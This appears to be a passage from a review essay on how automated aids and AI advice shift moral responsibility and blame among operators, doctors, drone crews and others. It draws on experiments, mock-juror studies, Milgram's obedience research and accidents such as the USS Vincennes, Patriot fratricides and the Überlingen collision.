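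In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it transferred significantly less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, which suggests that some people may seek out a moral buffer rather than only being affected by one that a designer has provided.

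People chose whether to involve the AI, so the lower transfers might reflect the kind of person who did. But selfish people are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI. They may have had more to gain from it, since keeping the money would otherwise have troubled them more. Most operators can't choose their aid, but many can choose when to consult it. A doctor or official who dreads a decision may have a similar reason to ask the computer first.

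## Studies of how other people assign blame

People who consult an AI before a hard decision may hope that others will blame them less if it goes wrong. Researchers test whether this happens by describing a harmful decision to people who took no part in it and asking them who was responsible.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage, and warned that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to an operator who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

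*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes one of her explanations, which concerns aircraft certification. Many accidents arise from how pilots and automation interact, but no certificate covers that interaction. If the autopilot did everything its certificate required, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. The paper applies the same idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug. The blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

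Accidents can show that operators were blamed, but it takes an experiment to tell whether they would have been blamed less without the automation. In an experiment, researchers can change the aid and keep the rest of the story the same.

### When a machine shares the blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with real money at a German university. Each of 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was either another participant or a program that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment depended on this choice could add up to 40 units (four euros) to the chooser's payment, or deduct up to the same amount, for each possible choice and result.

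After a failure, people gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to someone who had delegated to the program, a significant difference. When the agent was human, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, which did not differ significantly. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine more easily than to another person.

The experiment gives only weak support for that comparison. Delegating to the program saved people about 44 cents, but the researchers did not test whether delegating to a person saved them less. Their reported figures imply a difference of about 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who delegate also give up control of the answer, whereas an operator with a command display can still refuse to follow it.

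Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an aid that leaves the person in control. In their main study, 746 people each read one version of a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as a car with priority approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could give advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the assistant was either active or inactive. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100.

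After a crash, the driver's average responsibility rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was not, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. People still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, people gave the driver and the active assistant about equal responsibility, so the assistant got more credit for a good result than blame for a bad one. Voice and vibration produced similar ratings.

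In a follow-up, 194 people read about the crash with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and an aid only if the aid is an AI. The aid's ratings support this well, because an active AI attracted responsibility and an active device did not. The evidence from the driver's ratings is weaker, because they fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. This fall was not significant in the researchers' model, but its confidence interval (about 6 to 29 points) overlaps a good deal with the interval for the AI (about 17 to 38). An aid that seems intelligent may therefore attract some blame without excusing the operator much more than a simple instrument would.

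### Who chose the harmful action

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied who gave the instructions and who carried them out. Participants read about a person and an AI involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Who hacked the accounts | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
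|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking | Person | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money | Person | 94 | 25 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose to hack when the instruction specified only the goal. When the instruction also specified hacking, they blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as bound by its instructions but expect a human to refuse.

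An AI that tells a person to hack bank accounts resembles a command display, and people did not excuse the person for following its instruction. But hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong. People may judge a doctor more kindly for following a plausible recommendation that turns out to be mistaken.

### Why the findings conflict

Studies of other decisions have produced conflicting results. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises research on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. People held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, and about as responsible as if a human adviser had contributed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), by contrast, people held someone more responsible for a bad moral outcome if their teammate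 was an AI than if it was another person. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no support for the shifts in blame they expected, whether a judge agreed or disagreed with an algorithm.

Some of these findings are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an active aid with one who did not, while the research on teams compared an AI teammate with a human one. An operator with an AI aid could receive less blame than someone who acts alone, but more than someone who shares the work with a colleague. Elish compares the blame people receive with the control they had. Longin's driver could still be in a moral crumple zone if the blame that remained after the AI reduced it was more than the driver's control justified.

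Observers also take control into account when they know who had it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user much less if the AI had chosen to hack, but they had read a story that made clear who decided what. After a real accident, the public has to work this out from news reports and official statements, which may describe the operator's last action more clearly than the machine's design. Experiments with clear stories could therefore underestimate how often operators become moral crumple zones.

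The result may depend on who else participants can blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI barely changed. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the user had asked only for money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault with and without the AI as an option. Courts can normally blame only people and organisations, so studies that let participants blame the AI may understate how much blame operators would face in court.

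People may also want someone to punish even when nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, discuss the philosopher John Danaher's argument that this desire could lead people to blame the wrong person. They asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was human or an AI.

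Organisations may find it harder than individuals to use an AI as an excuse. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a Dutch experiment in which 2,483 people held public bodies to the same standard whether an algorithm or staff discriminated. But they assigned more responsibility when the algorithm was developed in-house than when it was developed externally.

### Doctors who accept or reject advice

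Lay jurors decide many of the US medical negligence cases that go to trial, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as mock jurors in fictional cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks.

Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor followed the advice or chose the other dose, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

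In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. They also tested 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
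|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Large | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Large | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had recommended the other one, whether they gave the standard dose or the large one. Giving the standard dose instead of the large one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI protected doctors more than following normal practice did.

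In this story, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it, and Tobia and colleagues treat the advice as right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants were therefore more forgiving of a doctor who followed wrong advice than of one who overrode correct advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults in 2023, but agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept advice would grow as medical AI became more common. The smaller effect may reflect changing attitudes or differences between the samples. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose.

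### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

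Part of this penalty may be fair. An AI's detection of a bleed is evidence that the bleed was visible, and it gives the radiologist a warning that one working without AI would not have. But jurors also judge with hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, it is hard to convince jurors that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. An AI's warning could make the miss look even less excusable.

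When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is perfect unless told otherwise.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI.

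The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants must have been responding to how the decision was made. They may have valued an independent opinion or the extra time spent on the scan, since the radiologist who first read it without the AI read it twice. The AI was right in both versions, so the experiment does not show whether reading the scan first without the AI would protect a radiologist from blame for following a wrong AI.

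### The incentive to follow an aid

If people punish overriding correct advice more than following wrong advice, an operator has a reason to follow an aid even when they doubt it. Suppose a doctor thinks the probability that the advice is wrong is q. Let F be the chance of liability after following wrong advice, and O the chance after overriding correct advice. If both mistakes would do equal harm, following the advice carries less legal risk when:

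q × F < (1 − q) × O

This is the same as q < O / (F + O). If F and O are equal, the doctor is safer following the advice only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is also the best rule for the patient. If we take the brain-bleed results as a rough guide, F is 0.50 and O is 0.75, which raises the limit on q from 50 to 60 per cent. A doctor who cared only about legal risk would then follow advice they thought had a 55 per cent chance of being wrong.

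Most doctors care about harm to the patient as well as blame. Tobia and colleagues say that a doctor who is extremely confident that the advice will hurt the patient could, and should, let that outweigh the legal protection of following it. The incentive probably matters most when the doctor has doubts but no strong evidence.

Both kinds of display can create this incentive. The chemotherapy AI used a command display, since it recommended a dose, while the radiology AI used a status display, since it only flagged a scan as abnormal. Command displays probably affect more decisions, because a doctor who accepts a diagnosis can still choose between several treatments, but a doctor who is given a recommended treatment has to override it to choose another. None of these experiments compared the two displays in the same case.

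Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk if their assessments did not match an AI's recommendations. One said that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died, so doctors may expect blame whether or not they follow the AI. The incentive may not extend to every profession, because Ozer and colleagues found no such pattern for judges.

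### Mock jurors and real courts

Mock jurors judge under very different conditions from real jurors. They usually read a short story alone and answer within minutes, and their answers have no consequences for the doctor. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants knew that the treatment had caused the harm, which the two sides in a real case might dispute. They heard no expert witnesses, whereas a real jury would probably hear one expert defend the decision to reject the AI and another attack it. Each experiment used only one or two cases, and people might judge a different drug or a more urgent decision differently.

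The German physicians are closer to the people who influence such cases in Germany, but they came from academic hospitals and may have had less legal experience than court-appointed experts. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study directly.

Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the expected verdict still affects what the two sides will accept. Liability can also influence doctors indirectly, through hospital policies and the way insurers manage risk. If a hospital's lawyers believe that juries punish doctors for overriding an AI, they may advise doctors to follow it, even if no court has ever punished a doctor for overriding one.

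## Evidence on distance from the people harmed

Distance was Cummings's first reason for expecting an interface to act as a moral buffer, but an operator can be far from the people harmed whether or not the display recommends an action. A drone crew thousands of miles from a target may have only a status display, such as live video of a house. If they feel less responsible than soldiers on the ground, a command display can't be the cause. Distance likewise can't explain why a doctor at the bedside who follows an aid's instruction to withdraw treatment would feel less responsible than a colleague without the aid.

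Physical distance also differs from being unable to see the victim. A cruise missile operator and a drone crew may be equally far from the people they kill, but the drone crew can watch them.

### Milgram's experiments

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told a participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks rose in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

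In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram describes four versions of his experiment that brought the learner progressively closer to the teacher. In the first, the learner was in another room, and the teacher heard only pounding on the wall. In the second, the teacher could hear him complain and scream. In the third, the learner sat a few feet away. In the fourth, the learner refused to touch the shock plate after 150 volts, so the teacher had to force his hand onto it.

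Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, list how many people went on to 450 volts in these and Milgram's other experiments, including two that kept the learner in another room but changed something else:

| Learner | Orders to continue | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, pounds on the wall | Yes | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, audible | Yes | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
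| In the same room | Yes | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| In the same room, teacher holds his hand down | Yes | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| In another room, audible, a friend or relative | Yes | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| In another room, audible | No, teacher chooses the shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Cummings writes that 70 per cent of people in Milgram's obedience experiments refused when the learner was "in sight", compared with 35 per cent when he was remote. The 70 per cent comes from the version in which the teacher had to touch the learner. When the two were in the same room without physical contact, 60 per cent refused. Nearness still seems to have made a difference, but Cummings's comparison overstates the effect of seeing the victim.

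None of the four versions tested the effect of sight alone, because teachers could see the learner only when he was in the same room. The closest equivalent to a video feed, which shows a victim who is far away, was a pilot study in which teachers could dimly see the learner through silvered glass. Many turned their heads away but kept giving shocks. One explained, "I didn't want to see the consequences of what I had done."

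The last two rows of the table suggest that physical distance was not the most important factor. When the learner was a friend or relative, far fewer people obeyed, even though he was as far away as in the second version. Removing the orders had the largest effect. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that teachers who could choose any shock level averaged less than 60 volts, below the point where the learner first showed discomfort.

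When Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's experiments, the learner's proximity and the experimenter's orders each predicted obedience separately. A recommendation is weaker than an order, so these results do not show how much a recommendation would matter. But they are a good reason not to attribute an effect to distance when orders may have caused it.

The experimenter's distance also mattered. When he left the room and could be reached only by telephone, 9 of 40 people went to 450 volts. Drone crews may be far from their targets but in close contact with their commanders, a combination that, on this evidence, would make them more likely to obey.

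Milgram's experiments are hard to compare. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues want to vary physical distance within a single experiment, because Milgram ran his versions at different times and the differences between them may have causes other than distance. The samples were also small, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent when the teacher had to touch the learner could easily be due to chance. In another pair of experiments, Milgram changed only the actors, and the number who obeyed fell from 26 of 40 to 20.

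Haslam and colleagues add that researchers searching Milgram's archives have found troubling differences between his reports and what happened in the laboratory. Psychologists also disagree about why people continued. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes evidence that participants were committed to the goals of science and had not simply surrendered their judgement to the experimenter. If so, drone crews who believe in their mission might behave similarly, but hospital staff with no particular loyalty to new software might not.

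### Grossman's claim about killing

Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, claims that soldiers' resistance to killing falls as their distance from the enemy grows. As Cummings describes it, Grossman's scale runs from hand-to-hand combat, where resistance is highest, through grenades, rifles and snipers to bombers and artillery. Grossman reports virtually no cases of people refusing to fire from a great distance. He adds that screens and thermal sights create a separate, "mechanical" distance.

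The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing On Killing Remotely* (2022) traces this line of work to S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed in 1947 that fewer than a quarter of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Critics have accused Marshall of fabricating and falsifying interviews. The reviewer believes later work has generally confirmed a natural reluctance to kill, and describes how Wayne Phelps has extended Grossman's thesis to drone crews.

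Even if Marshall's figure were right, it would not show that reluctance falls with distance. Soldiers may hold their fire because they are afraid or have no clear target. Artillery crews fire from farther away than infantry, but they also often work in teams and can't see whom they hit. Grossman's scale does not separate range from sight either. A sniper who can see a man's face through a scope counts as more distant than a soldier who throws a grenade over a wall.

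### What drone crews see

An armed drone's crew includes a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the camera. Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who studied these crews, explains that the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target while the weapon is in flight, and that both watch the video throughout the attack.

Drone crews may know their targets well. In Air Force Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm says remote warfare may require more intimacy with a target than conventional air warfare does, because crews track some people for weeks, months or even years. *The Distance Paradox*, on British Reaper drone crews, describes a "visual intimacy" that may make targets seem human again despite the physical distance.

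Some crew members describe strong reactions. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes one who had killed from both conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised to find that "the body's reactions are the same". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*, about 74 per cent of the pilots Campo interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike. These accounts make it unlikely that a screen always produces detachment, but they don't show whether the same pilots would have reacted more strongly at close range.

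### Distress among drone crews

Most of the larger studies measured mental health, particularly post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,094 US Air Force drone crew, about 49 per cent of those eligible. Nearly 11 per cent reported high distress, compared with about 20 per cent in a 2010 survey of 670 crew.

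*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the records of 2,856 enlisted drone operators and 675,692 other enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) covers 715 Air Force crew who had all seen at least one traumatic event in real time.

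| Drone crew | What researchers counted | Drone crew affected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 2010 | High PTSD symptoms | 5% | 2% of noncombatant airmen; 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |
| US Air Force, 2012 | High PTSD symptoms | 1.6% | The same estimate for returning soldiers |
| US Army, 2012–2014 | PTSD diagnoses | 3.3% | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |
| US Air Force, exposed to trauma | Met the symptom criteria for PTSD | 6.2% | No outside group |

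Whether drone crews seem badly affected depends largely on the comparison group. In 2010 they reported more symptoms than airmen who did not fight, but fewer than soldiers who had been to war. We would expect roughly this pattern if watching combat on a screen is stressful but less so than being in danger. We would also expect it if distance has no effect on how people feel about killing, since crews at home are spared many other horrors of war.

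The Army operators in Nelson and colleagues' study were younger than other soldiers, had higher aptitude scores and were less likely to have been deployed to combat. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, operators' risk of a PTSD diagnosis was still 34 per cent lower. This may be because events on a screen lose their emotional impact with repetition, which would support Cummings. But the Army may have selected more resilient people as operators, or operators may have hidden symptoms so that they could keep working. The researchers followed people for only about two and a half years on average. The Army also used its drones largely for reconnaissance, so many operators may never have fired a weapon.

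*Mental health disorders, behavioral health problems, fatigue* found that in US Air Force records from 2003 to 2019, pilots of drones and of crewed aircraft both had a lower risk of mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs. Other drone crew had a higher risk of PTSD. Drone pilots and sensor operators are equally far from the target, so physical distance can't explain this difference, but selection, rank or duties might. By contrast, Norrholm's 2023 literature review concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than those of crewed aircraft.

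Evidence from other countries is limited. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) tested 41 Israeli operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were below the diagnostic cut-offs, but the study had no outside comparison group. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* found that 41 per cent of a British sample reported potentially hazardous drinking.

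### Moral injury and responsibility

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or turmoil after someone does or witnesses something that violates their ethical beliefs. It is closer to Cummings's concern than PTSD is, but there is less evidence about how common it is. *A thematic analysis of the moral injury, psychological distress* drew on interviews with ten Reaper crew members and linked moral injury to traumatic scenes on screen, poor psychological training and intense scrutiny of their work. A US Air Force research presentation, AFRL (2026), offers a model in which watching combat contributes to moral injury and social support protects against it.

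If moral injury comes partly from a person's own actions, crews who launch strikes should have more of it than crews who only watch. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) say that crews who launch strikes do have more moral injury, and more guilt and shame. However, one of the studies they cite for this, by Nelson and colleagues, did not compare the two groups.

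The 2019 survey by Chappelle and colleagues provides better evidence about responsibility. Crew members were more likely to meet the symptom criteria for PTSD if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, or if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Some people therefore feel responsible for deaths they have seen only on a screen. The survey can't show whether this feeling causes the symptoms or whether people who already have symptoms are more likely to blame themselves.

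Workload makes all of these results harder to interpret. In the 2012 survey, crews named understaffing, long hours, changing shifts and extra duties as their main sources of stress, and none listed combat among them. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress. Longer hours may also mean more time watching people die, as Chappelle and colleagues point out, so it is difficult to separate the effects of tiredness from those of exposure to violence.

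Survey results also depend on who answers and how honestly. Chappelle and colleagues kept responses anonymous because crews might fear for their careers or security clearances, but about half of those eligible did not take part. The US government has since ordered a new study of drone crews' mental health. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the defence bill gave the Pentagon one year from signing to send unclassified results to Congress.

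### Why distress does not show careful decisions

Someone can be very upset by what they are doing and still continue. Milgram asked participants how tense they had felt at the worst moment, and those who obeyed to the end reported slightly more tension than those who refused. A drone crew that refuses doubtful strikes may likewise have less to regret than one that carries them out. Distress could even make decisions worse, since Chappelle and colleagues warn that it probably increases the risk of mistakes.

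C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports some rare evidence about decisions. Campo found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but did not, because they thought the situation did not call for it or the strike would cause too much collateral damage. People at a great distance can therefore decide not to fire, although Grossman found almost no refusals at long range. But these pilots had not been ordered to fire, so they were not disobeying anyone. We also can't tell whether 22 is a large number without knowing how often crews fired when they should not have.

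### What a screen would have to show

To explain the effect of nearness, Milgram proposed that seeing a victim may arouse empathy, makes the victim harder to forget and connects the act with its effect. Video could keep the consequences vivid in all these ways if it showed recognisable people before the decision and the result afterwards. A map symbol labelled "hostile" is also a status display, but it would probably do none of this. Footage of the aftermath alone comes too late to affect that decision, though it might affect the next one.

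Other effects of nearness are harder to reproduce through an interface. Milgram suggested that people may feel ashamed when a victim can see them, and that a victim in the same room can become an ally against the experimenter. People watched through a drone's camera can't see its operators or plead with them.

A vivid display may not always encourage restraint, because it can also bring the operator closer to the people a strike might save. One sensor operator quoted by Lee watched a prisoner being beheaded and could not stop it. Another crew member justified killing an insurgent on the grounds that it might save an allied soldier. Designers therefore influence decisions by choosing whom the operator sees. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster response, where software has already filtered and ranked what appears on the screen.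 Longo's argument is based on a literature review and includes no experiment.

No study appears to have directly tested whether more vivid displays lead to better decisions about attacks. Salatino's experiment on time pressure showed all participants a picture of the outcome after every decision, so it had no group without pictures for comparison. A suitable experiment would give some operators live video and others map symbols, then give half of each group a recommendation. If the targets and the accuracy of the information were the same for everyone, researchers could measure the separate effects of vividness and recommendations on wrongful attacks and on how responsible operators felt.

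## Accidents and systems in use

Accidents provide evidence about trained crews in real danger, which most experiments can't. Investigators can often reconstruct what a screen showed and how long the crew had to respond, but they can't rerun the event with a different display.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing.

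The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing. Cummings explains that controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Aegis did not tell the crew to fire, so this was a status display, but it lacked important information. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

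Cummings, relying on a later account, writes that the investigation traced the accident to inadequate and overly complex displays. Fogarty's report attributes the accident more to the crew. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing, and the investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led some of the crew to distort correct data. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the report as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still wanted the Navy to look at ways of showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The two explanations are compatible, because people who expect an attack are more likely to misjudge a trend they have to work out for themselves.

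Later analysts also suggested that operators may have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. During the encounter, the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a military aircraft elsewhere, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the military aircraft's altitude. If that happened, a display of the rate of change would have made the mistake more convincing, because it would have shown a descent.

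The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. The crew therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, even though the official report emphasised their errors more than the design of the screens.

Cummings also mentions two civilian accidents in which a status display misled people. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients lethal doses between 1985 and 1987. If a technician entered the wrong settings and then corrected them on the screen, the machine could still deliver a massive overdose. The only sign of trouble was the message "Malfunction 54". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light went out when the control system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators concluded that the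 valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Neither display recommended an action, but a false status can lead operators to disaster as readily as a false command if they have no easy way to check it.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

The Patriot air defence system classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, so it works as a command display. In its automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it a veto system. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes switching to automatic mode as "trading control to the computer".

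Patriot crews had good reason to rely on automatic mode, because ballistic missiles approach too fast for people to handle every step of an interception. Hawley and colleagues report that crews successfully engaged ballistic missiles in this mode in both Gulf wars. But Hawley and colleagues also describe an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 war, caused by the system misclassifying what it was tracking.

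Two of these attacks killed three people in total. On 23 March 2003 (Cummings dates the war to 2004), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

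The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover many weapons from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to get information from elsewhere. The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

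The ten-second veto that Cummings describes is much shorter than the time investigators found in the Tornado case. The two figures may measure different things, since a crew can watch a track for a minute and still have only seconds to intervene once the system is ready to fire.

This crew had little evidence against the classification, so it is hard to say that they showed automation bias. Changing the display from a command to a status would probably not have helped. If the screen shows a missile heading for their own radar, a crew have only one sensible response, whether or not it also recommends firing. A display that showed how well the track fitted the criteria, or what else it might be, would have given them a better reason to wait.

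The board's job was to find causes rather than to assign blame. The causes it listed included the software, rules of engagement, training, communications and the Tornado's own equipment, so no single person controlled all of them. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, likewise criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software.

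### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, 52 of them children, collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gave the crews correct instructions. The Boeing's crew followed them, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller who told them to do the opposite of what TCAS had instructed.

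TCAS has both a status display and a command display. The traffic advisory is the status display. A voice says "traffic, traffic" and the screen highlights the other aircraft. This helps the pilots look for the aircraft and prepares them to act, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre in response, partly because the system measures the other aircraft's direction imprecisely. The resolution advisory is the command display. A voice tells the pilots to climb or descend, for example, and coloured bands on an instrument show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid.

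TCAS decides when to issue each advisory mainly by estimating the time until the two aircraft are closest. In simplified form, the calculation is:

time remaining = distance between the aircraft / closing speed

At the altitude of these two aircraft, the threshold is 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, which gives status, and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, which gives a command. If two aircraft are closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second, the pilots receive the traffic advisory when the aircraft are 9.6 nautical miles apart and the resolution advisory at 7 nautical miles.

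The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend", and the crew comply |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
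| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the conflict, but the crew kept descending. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

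The crew therefore had two commands, one from a person and one from a machine, and their rules didn't make clear which took priority. The investigators found that international rules, national rules and the airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as a backup. In this case, the pilots' error was giving too little weight to an automated aid.

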